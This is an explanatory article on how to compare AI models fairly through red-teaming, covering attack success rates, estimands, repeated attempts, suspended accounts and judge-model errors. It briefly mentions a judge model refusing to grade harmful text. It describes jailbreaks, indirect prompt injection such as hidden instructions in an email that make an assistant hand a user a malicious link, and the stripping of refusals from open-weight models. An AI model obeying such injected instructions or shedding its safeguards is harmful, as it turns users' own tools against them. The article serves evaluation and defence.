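# Comparing AI models by red-teaming: how to draw sound conclusions from head-to-head tests

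## What a head-to-head red-team comparison involves

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teaming usually produces a list of faults for the developer to fix.

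Testers now also attack several models in one campaign and publish the results side by side, reporting, for example, that attacks succeeded in 1% of attempts on one model and 8% on another. Such a gap sometimes reflects a real difference between the models, but it can also come from how the testers scored the answers, how hard they tried, what they had learnt by the time they reached the second model, or luck.

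### Who attacks, what they want and what they attack

Developers use both in-house red teams and outside testers. The outsiders may be experts in relevant fields, academic groups, specialist red-teaming firms, or members of the public who compete for prizes in open arenas (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Some testers write every prompt by hand, while others generate attacks with software, often another language model. In many campaigns, people find a promising line of attack and software produces variations on it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's in-house team started by testing by hand and turned to software when the number of products grew too large.

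Some attackers pose as users and try to get harmful help that the developer wants the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Other attackers try to hijack an agent, which is a model that acts for its user with tools like email or a web browser. In this kind of attack, also called indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant then gives the user a malicious link.

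Testers almost always attack a target system, which is the model together with its settings, its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and its safeguards. A safeguard is anything that stops harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, or monitoring that catches suspicious accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining several safeguards, because each has weaknesses.

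In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. For the security tests, CAISI left the developers' filters on for the American models and added none to GLM-5.2 or the other open-weight models, since people who host such models themselves would run them that way. That choice is sensible for a reader deciding what to deploy. But because the tests compare models together with any filters they have, the results alone cannot show how much of a difference comes from GLM-5.2's training and how much from the missing filters.

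### From an attempt to a rate

A tester chooses an attack goal, which is one harmful result to obtain, and tries to achieve it against one target system. A judge then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain words or actions, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successes. A goal may take many attempts, so an ASR means little unless readers know whether it is a share of attempts or of goals.

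*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The organiser, Gray Swan, sells security testing, and several developers of the tested models sponsored the event and supplied co-authors. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without the user noticing. A program checked the action. A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. Most scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The researchers based the cut-off of 7 on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

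Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked only 67,634 times. As a share of those requests, the overall success rate is 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but one is per attempt and the other is per verdict request. A reader who compared the 3.2% from this competition with a 12.8% from another might see a fourfold difference in safety that didn't exist.

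Judges can also fail to return a usable verdict. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested several language models as judges for *HELM Safety*, a 2024 leaderboard of 24 models. On the hardest set of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict only 73% of the time, mainly because it refused to grade harmful text. Verdicts were therefore most likely to be missing for the worst answers.

Attacks can be static or adaptive. A tester prepares a static attack in advance and sends it unchanged to every model, but revises an adaptive attack based on how the target responds. Static attacks are useful for comparison because every model faces the same test, but they become less informative over time as developers learn to block the known ones, while real attackers tailor theirs to the target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives these limitations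 as the main reason to bring in human competitors.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used both public attacks and attacks tailored to the model. It first drew on 31 public hijacking attacks and scored each model on the attack that worked best against it. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, so it scored zero. CAISI then ran an automated system that searches for attacks suited to the particular model, on a single task and over five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to take longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, but less time than the American closed ones. The first result alone would have given no reason to rank GLM-5.2 below any other model.

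### Searching for flaws and measuring rates

When red-teaming is a search for faults, one example is enough to show that a fault exists. Ahmad and colleagues recount that testers of the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). An existence proof does not show how common the fault is. Bullwinkel and colleagues note this limit in their own findings, since a language model's answers vary from one run to the next and a prompt that worked once may work nearly always or hardly ever.

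A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works in the research lab of a security vendor, calculates how much such a result shows on a benchmark of 520 prompts, treating each prompt as an independent trial. If a system produces harmful output on one prompt in 100, its chance of getting through all 520 without a failure is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, so a result with no failures all but rules out such a system. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance rises to 59%, and at one in 2,000 it is 77%. When failures are this rare, passing all 520 prompts does little to distinguish a system from one that fails half as often.

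Unlike a search, a head-to-head comparison needs a rate for each model, and any difference between the rates has to come from the models themselves. Kaur observes that an attack success rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, how the testers drew their sample, and the threat model, which states who is attacking, for what purpose, and with what access and resources. Changing any of these other factors changes the rate even though the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several such factors from earlier research, including who is on the red team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make.

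Red-teaming is still useful, and much of its value comes from letting skilled testers choose what to pursue. A tester who drops an unproductive attack after five minutes and spends the afternoon on a promising one is searching well for failures. But this freedom makes it harder to compare models, because each model gets a different test.

### Who uses the comparisons

Buyers can use red-team comparisons to choose a model. Microsoft lets customers of its model catalogue look for the safest model at a given level of quality, with safety measured by attack success rate. Developers quote comparisons in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Governments also run their own comparisons, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

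Public leaderboards also compare models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives break rates per attempt, from 0.3% to 11.4%, for the 24 models in its November 2026 challenge. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by what it would cost to break them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds insurers, investors and policymakers to those who need evidence about safety but cannot gather it themselves. Most of them will see the ranking but little of the test behind it. For example, a hospital choosing between two assistants has no practical way to find out whether the same team attacked both, or whether it did so in the same week.

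### How medicine compares treatments

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Suppose doctors prescribe two drugs for the same disease, and patient records show more deaths among those who took drug B. Drug B may be worse, but doctors may also have given it to their sickest patients. If they did, the severity of the illness affected both which drug patients got and whether they survived, and the records mix its effect with the drug's.

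That blending is called confounding. In a red-team comparison, a confounder is something that differs between the models' tests, affects the result and is not a property of the models.

A comparative effectiveness trial compares two or more treatments that are already in real use. If the trial is randomised, a computer, not a doctor, assigns each patient a treatment at random. The groups are then similar in severity of illness, age and even factors nobody thought to record, apart from chance imbalances that tend to shrink as the groups grow. Treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups, so it is the natural explanation if one group does better by more than chance would readily produce.

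A red-team comparison of AI models fairly closely parallels a clinical trial, with the models as the treatments, the testers and their attack goals as the patients, and a successful attack as a death. Chouldechova and colleagues draw the same parallel with an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. That difference is a fact about the patients in the trial, but saying the new treatment is better is a claim about other patients and needs an argument. Going from "our attacks succeeded more often against B" to "B is less safe" needs an argument for the same reason.

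Randomising does not fix every problem in a trial. It won't correct the readings if the clinic weighs one group on a faulty scale, and it can't show whether three-year survival was the right thing to measure.

### Two models, A and B

In an invented example, a team makes 100 attempts against each of two models, and 4 succeed against model A and 9 against model B. On those figures, B breaks more than twice as often as A.

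In this example, the team tested A first, so the same testers had more practice by the time they tested B. Their judge was a language model, and they had checked its verdicts against human ones only on A's answers. Halfway through the attempts on B, B's provider updated its filters.

Quite different stories fit these numbers, and more than one may be true at once:

- B's safeguards may really be weaker, though the true gap could be larger or smaller than five points.
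- The testers may have improved. They came to B knowing which approaches had failed on A, and in the opposite order A might have had the higher count.
- The judge may make different mistakes on B. Perhaps B likes to open with an agreeable sentence and then give nothing useful, and the judge counts that as a success. Or perhaps it overlooks real successes because B words them unusually, and the true count is above 9.
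- The filter update means that the 100 attempts went to two different target systems. The 9% is then an average over both, and may describe neither the old B nor the one now on sale. If the new filters are stricter, they pulled B's count down while the testers' practice was pushing it up.
- The attempts may not have been equal. One attempt can be a single message or an hour of patient conversation, and the count of 100 is the same either way.
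- It may be chance. With so few successes on each side, the same team could repeat all 200 attempts on unchanged systems and get a noticeably different pair of numbers.

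## Defining the quantity being compared

The team has to define what the 4% and 9% are supposed to measure before it can ask whether practice or luck produced the gap between them. Someone choosing between A and B wants to know how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed against each model, including attacks this team never tried.

Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to learn the estimand, and the number it obtains an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues build their argument on this distinction. An attack success rate is an estimate, and a claim that one system is safer than another is a claim about the estimands behind their rates. They argue that such a comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are quantities it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those estimands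 accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues again use the imaginary trial of a new treatment against the standard one. Suppose the researchers counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three years on the standard one. Patients on standard care had an extra year in which to die, which might explain the whole gap in survival. Recruiting ten thousand more patients would make both figures more precise but no more comparable. No serious medical study would make this mistake, but they find that its equivalent is common in red-teaming.

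Matching the years still wouldn't prove that the new treatment is better, because a doctor would also want to know about side effects and cost. Deciding whether one model is "safer" than another takes the same kind of judgement, because a team can estimate a success rate perfectly even if that rate is a poor measure of safety.

### Success criteria, goals and conditions

To say exactly what a rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model as M = (s, D, C).

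The success criterion, s, takes a request and the system's answer, and returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. It represents the correct verdict, such as the one experts on a provider's usage policy would reach. Testers usually can't consult those experts on every answer, so they use a judge, which makes mistakes.

D is the distribution of goals, which specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets. The testers' prompts should be a fair sample from it. C is the set of attack conditions, including the attacker's knowledge and resources, and whether the attacker develops the attack on the target or on another model.

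If the attacker gets one attempt at each goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(L(P′; φ); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

Here P is the original request, P′ is the version the attacker sends, L is the target system and φ is its settings, such as the system prompt. α is the chance that one attack under conditions C, with a goal picked at random from D, produces a truly harmful answer. Changing s, D, C or φ gives a different α, even if L is the same model.

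A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that rate without error, but it would be useless as a measure of harm.

Most jailbreak studies count any compliance with a harmful request as a safety failure, but an answer can comply and still be useless. CAISI therefore measured both how often GLM-5.2 fully complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. On malicious cyber requests, the most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the detail, so an attacker who wanted usable instructions might have done better without the jailbreak. CAISI scored answers to its biology questions for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as much as a detailed right one.

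### One attempt or 392

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an early open-weight model from Meta. Their own attack, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the older attack, GCG.

For GCG, the researchers ran 500 preparation steps on each goal, then took one answer and judged it. For Generation Exploitation, they collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. The 0.31 is therefore the success rate with one answer per goal, while the 0.89 is roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 answers was harmful.

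A little probability shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at some goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this comes to 98%. An attack that worked once in a hundred tries on every goal would therefore score above 0.89 if its users counted successes this way. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from the two published numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would credit GCG with the best of 392 versions from its 500 steps.

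ASR@k is the share of goals reached at least once within k attempts. It depends on both the average of p, the chance of success per attempt, and how p varies from goal to goal. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this when they collected 49 answers to each of 100 prompts from two Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. That small increase matters over 49 attempts, because a 5% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success.

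Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether elaborate jailbreaks did better than simply asking again. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, but had given the plain, unmodified prompts only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat, which was among the safest models in the original study. The plain prompts reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. This shows that a jailbreak scored on the best of 50 tries needs to be compared with plain prompts scored the same way. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The model is also long out of date, so the result doesn't show how current models respond to repetition.

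### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

The same arithmetic can change which of two models looks safer. In another invented example, testers pursue 100 goals. Each attempt on model A has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. Each attempt on model B has a 50% chance of success on 10 of the goals and no chance on the other 90. A's ASR@k is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, and B's is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ).

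| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

Model A looks safer with up to five attempts, and model B looks safer with six or more. A team that stopped at one attempt and a team that made 100 would publish opposite rankings, even though both measured correctly.

Which ranking matters depends on the attacker. A is the better choice against people who try once and move on, while B is better against people who persist, unless they want one of the ten goals on which B is weak, which they can expect to reach in about two attempts. If those ten are the most dangerous on the list, B's 10% is not very reassuring. Averaging over 100 goals gives every goal the same weight, which is a choice about D even if the testers didn't realize they were making it.

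It is an easy mistake to apply the formula to an average success rate. In the example, B's average success rate per attempt is 5%. Putting p = 0.05 into the formula predicts that 100 attempts will reach 99.4% of the goals, when the true figure is 10%. The formula applies to one goal at a time, so testers have to calculate the probability for each goal and then average, which requires separate results for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates are often ambiguous, and that readers usually can't correct a mismatch later unless the testers logged their data in detail.

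Independence between attempts is also an assumption. It is reasonable for software that sends the same prompt repeatedly under the same settings, but not for a person who changes approach after each failure.

Testers can also take the best of several attacks instead of the best of several attempts. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI chose the strongest public hijacking attack separately for each model, attacker task and route into the agent. It made the choice on one set of scenarios and measured success on another, which estimates how an attacker would do after rehearsing on similar cases. Choosing and scoring on the same scenarios would have favoured attacks that succeeded there by chance. Sending one fixed attack to every model would instead have measured how well each model resists that particular attack.

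### Prompts that are not really harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts covering 16 categories of forbidden use, which they took from the policies of large AI providers. Without a jailbreak, the models still complied with many of the prompts at the first attempt. Compliance rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in certain categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One in the "Adult Content" category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for the political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy,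 a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

In a head-to-head test, prompts like these raise every model's rate. They also favour a model that refuses anything near sex or politics over one that answers ordinary questions about them. The resampling result of 0.83 is affected too, because it comes from the same 160 prompts, and some of the "successes" were presumably reasonable questions that the model eventually answered.

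CAISI avoided this problem in its cyber test by writing 30 requests that each state a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, so a refusal would be hard to grade without the stated purpose. But a sensible attacker would leave the purpose out. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it without stating such a purpose, a difference that a comparison using only openly malicious requests would have missed.

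### Which system the rate describes

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models also show how much a model's name can leave unspecified. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on the leading American models.

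CAISI has a stake in the results, although it doesn't sell testing. The US government's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". Still, a gap of 86 percentage points is far too large for small differences in set-up to explain. The comparison also used DeepSeek's most secure model, which made DeepSeek look better than an average of its three models would have.

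*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of through the company's own service. The 94% figure therefore applies most directly to people who run the models the same way. If DeepSeek's service adds filters, it is a different system from the one CAISI tested.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's service and other companies hosting the model might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Prompt-based tests also don't cover altered versions of the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can alter it to remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its misuse results as a lower bound. Resistance to jailbreaks offers hardly any protection against an attacker with the skill to do that, but the jailbreak rate is still relevant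 to less skilled misuse. It is also somewhat relevant to hijacking, because the company running the agent is defending against the attack and has no reason to remove the safeguards.

The filters are the main complication for the American models. CAISI kept them on for the security and safeguards tests but turned them off when it measured capability, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. A reader who takes a model's hacking score from one chapter and its refusal rate from another is combining figures for two different target systems.

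The same issue affects *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. But they had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the finding can't show that Kimi K3's safeguards are worse.

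The comparison also depends on each model's settings. Many models can reason at length before answering, and users can choose how much. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI printed the reasoning level beside each model's name: "xhigh" for two OpenAI models, and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek's model. These are the developers' own labels, and one company's "max" may not mean the same amount of reasoning as another's. Red-team testers could use each model's default setting, because most users will, or the setting at which each model is hardest to break. Either choice is defensible if they report it.

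Capability tests give some idea of how far settings can move a score, and it isn't safe to assume that red-team results vary less. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out the prompt that the model's developer recommends. CAISI also gets lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming benchmark, and suspects the cause is differences in the system prompt, the token budget and the software that runs the model as an agent. On an exploit-development benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's test in early July 2026 and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. If the weights were the same, the difference came from the set-up, the scoring or chance.

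With agents, the target system also includes the tools. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI used a test suite with four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, a messaging service and a bank), each with its own tools, and took the hijacking scenario as its basic unit. An agent that can't make payments can't send money to a thief, even if the model is easy to hijack. A hijacking rate therefore describes a model with particular tools in particular scenarios, and a ranking based on banking may not hold for a company whose agent only reads documents.

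### How drug regulators define an estimand

Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die of something unrelated, and statisticians who handle those patients differently can get different answers from the same data. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, addressed this in its E9(R1) guideline, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*.

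The guideline requires researchers to define the estimand before choosing their methods. As Prometrika's *Estimands Framework in Clinical Trials* quotes it, an estimand summarises "what the outcomes would be in the same patients under different treatment conditions". Most trials can give each patient only one treatment, so researchers have to infer what the other would have done. Red-teamers have an advantage because they can send the same goals to both models.

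An estimand has five parts, each with a fairly natural counterpart in red-teaming:

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | In a red-team comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug, dose and other permitted care | Model version, settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards |
| Population | Patients at a given stage of a disease | Attack goals, and the kind of attacker pursuing them |
| Variable | Survival after three years | Harmful result within k attempts |
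| Handling of intercurrent events | What to do about patients who stop the drug | What to do about suspended accounts |
| Summary | Difference between survival rates | Difference or ratio between success rates |

The choice of summary changes the impression a result makes. NIST's "12 times more likely" is a ratio, which would be the same for rates of 60% and 5% as for 1.2% and 0.1%. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would treat those two cases very differently.

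A complete estimand for two hypothetical models, A and B, might be the difference between them in the share of a fixed list of fraud goals that a skilled tester with one account reaches within 20 attempts. Both models would be tested as sold on 1 March, with default settings and the provider's filters on, and any goals remaining after a suspension would count as failures. Two teams that adopted this definition would at least be trying to measure the same thing.

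### Suspended accounts, blocks and testers who give up

The last clause of that sentence deals with an intercurrent event. ECA, a training body for the drug industry, describes these in *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process* as events that occur after treatment begins and either prevent researchers from observing the outcome or change its meaning. ICON's *Addendum Issued on Estimands and Sensitivity Analyses* (2018) lists the guideline's five strategies for handling them: treatment policy, composite, hypothetical, principal stratum and while on treatment.

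An invented example shows what each would mean in red-teaming. A tester plans to pursue 100 goals in random order against a hosted model. The provider suspends the account after the tester has tried 40 goals and achieved 8.

The composite strategy treats the event as part of the outcome. The provider caught the attacker, so the other 60 goals count as failures and the success rate is 8%. This suits a threat model in which the attacker has one account and can't easily get another.

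Under the while-on-treatment strategy, the tester counts only what happened before the suspension. The result is 8 out of 40, or 20%, which measures how well the system resists an attacker whom the provider hasn't yet noticed. The random order matters because a tester who started with the easy goals would get an inflated figure.

A treatment-policy estimand measures the final outcome of every case, whether or not it was interrupted. In a drug trial, patients who stop taking the drug still count in their original group. In a red-team test, the tester would respond to the interruption as a real attacker would, perhaps by continuing from another account if the provider has agreed to this, and the success rate would be calculated over all 100 goals. That rate can't be calculated from the existing data because the 60 remaining goals might all fail or all succeed, so it could be anywhere from 8%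 to 68%.

With the hypothetical strategy, the tester asks what would have happened if the provider never suspended anyone. The provider can help by exempting the tester's account from suspension. The result describes the model and its filters without the account monitoring, which is useful to a developer who wants to know how much each safeguard contributes but misleading as a description of the product on sale.

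The principal-stratum strategy restricts the comparison to cases in which the event would not occur under either treatment. Medical researchers usually have to guess which patients those are, but red-teamers can run each goal on both models and see which goals lead to a suspension, at least if suspensions are predictable. However, the goals that never lead to a suspension are probably milder, so they would be an odd basis for choosing the safer model.

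Testers need to find out why a provider blocked a request, because the same error message can have several causes. If a filter stopped a harmful request, the attempt failed. If the service was down, the attempt provides no evidence about safety and the tester should repeat it. Testing software that drops both as technical errors will overstate the success rate. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts, of which the filter blocks 100 and 10 succeed. The success rate is 5%, but dropping the blocked attempts doubles it to 10%. This mistake would make a hosted model look worse without affecting the result for a model that runs without filters on the tester's own servers.

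Testers who give up on goals create a similar problem, made harder because they choose when to stop. Suppose a tester pursues 100 goals on each of two models and reaches 8 on each, but abandons 60 goals on A and only 20 on B. Leaving out the abandoned goals gives 8 out of 40 for A and 8 out of 80 for B, which makes A look twice as easy to break. Counting them as failures gives 8% for both. That is better, though it may make A look safer than it is, because the tester might have reached more goals on A by persisting. Counting abandoned goals as failures is right if real attackers would give up at about the same point, but it is much less convincing if the attacker is a well-funded group that can keep going.

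The guideline's reporting rules are easy to apply to red-teaming. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, trial reports should give the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each treatment group, and researchers who want to change the estimand must formally amend the protocol. For red-teamers, this would mean publishing how many suspensions, blocks and abandoned goals each model had, and when they happened. It would also mean choosing the strategy for handling these events before the attacks begin. The 8% and the 20% in the suspension example come from the same log, so a developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever figure favours its model.

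## Scoring errors that differ between models

Even when a team has defined success precisely, the judge's mistakes can distort the comparison. Mistakes that are equally common on both models usually shrink the gap between the two success rates without reversing it, but mistakes that are more common on one model can make two equally safe models appear to differ.

### Equal accuracy, different success rates

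A judge can miss a real success or count a false one, so describing it takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, on average the judge will report

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the expected success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Working backwards from those figures gives the judge's error rates:

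| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Half of each system's answers are harmful. On System 1, the judge misses 24% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%, which is too low. On System 2, it misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%, which is too high. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but its errors create a 14-point gap that collecting more answers wouldn't close.

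If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With System 2's error rates on both models, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to an expected 6.

### Correcting the success rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 1 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 2. The correction comes from epidemiology, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is. The correction only works if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is larger than its FPR.

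Testers have to estimate TPR and FPR, normally by having people label a sample of the answers, which adds uncertainty. In an invented example, a judge scores 1,000 answers from System 2 and flags 600, or 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected rate would be 50%, with a wider interval of 45% to 55%, because the correction divides by TPR minus FPR (here 0.60), which magnifies the error. If they had estimated TPR from 50 harmful answers and FPR from 50 harmless ones, the interval would run from 36% to 64%. Most of the uncertainty would then come from those 100 human labels, so running the judge on another 10,000 answers would barely reduce it.

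Testers can calculate such an interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a language model to classify pairs of review comments as similar or dissimilar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, drawing slightly different error rates and a different sample of papers each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

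The smaller the difference between TPR and FPR, the wider the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wide it can get, using exam questions with known answers instead of attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that firmly excluded a tie. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

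The problem was the judge, whose true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler got a more useful result from PPI++, which starts from the human labels and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

### Why strong models are hardest to score

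Suppose attacks truly succeed against a model 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 2%. Real successes add 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%, to the reported rate, and false positives add 2% × 99%, or about 2%. The expected ASR is therefore 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. A model with twice the true rate would score 3.8%, so a twofold difference in safety would look like a 1.3-fold difference.

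Small differences in FPR also matter much more at this level. In the running example, the measured attack success rate was 4% for model A and 9% for model B. If the true rate were 2% for both, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 on both models and an FPR of 2% on A and 7% on B would be expected to score 3.8% of attacks on A and 8.7% of attacks on B as successes, which accounts for 4.9 of the 5 percentage points between them.

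Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives, because any attempt can be wrongly scored as a success. If its errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 2% will record at least one success within 50 attempts on 64% of the goals, even against a model that never produces anything harmful. With an FPR of 0.5%, the figure is 22%. Two perfectly safe models could therefore have very different values of ASR@50 if the judge's FPR differs between them.

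*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) In the case the researchers highlight, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

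A count of zero failures can also be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge recorded no failures. The correction then gives zero or a negative number, and without human labels nobody can tell how many failures the judge missed.

### What makes a judge's errors vary

The same study of 6,642 answers compared four safety judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. On answers to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary output, because another judge had already flagged every answer, which made them hard cases. Chance may also explain part of the 13-point difference, since some combinations of model and attack had little more than 100 labelled answers. Averaging several judges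 didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

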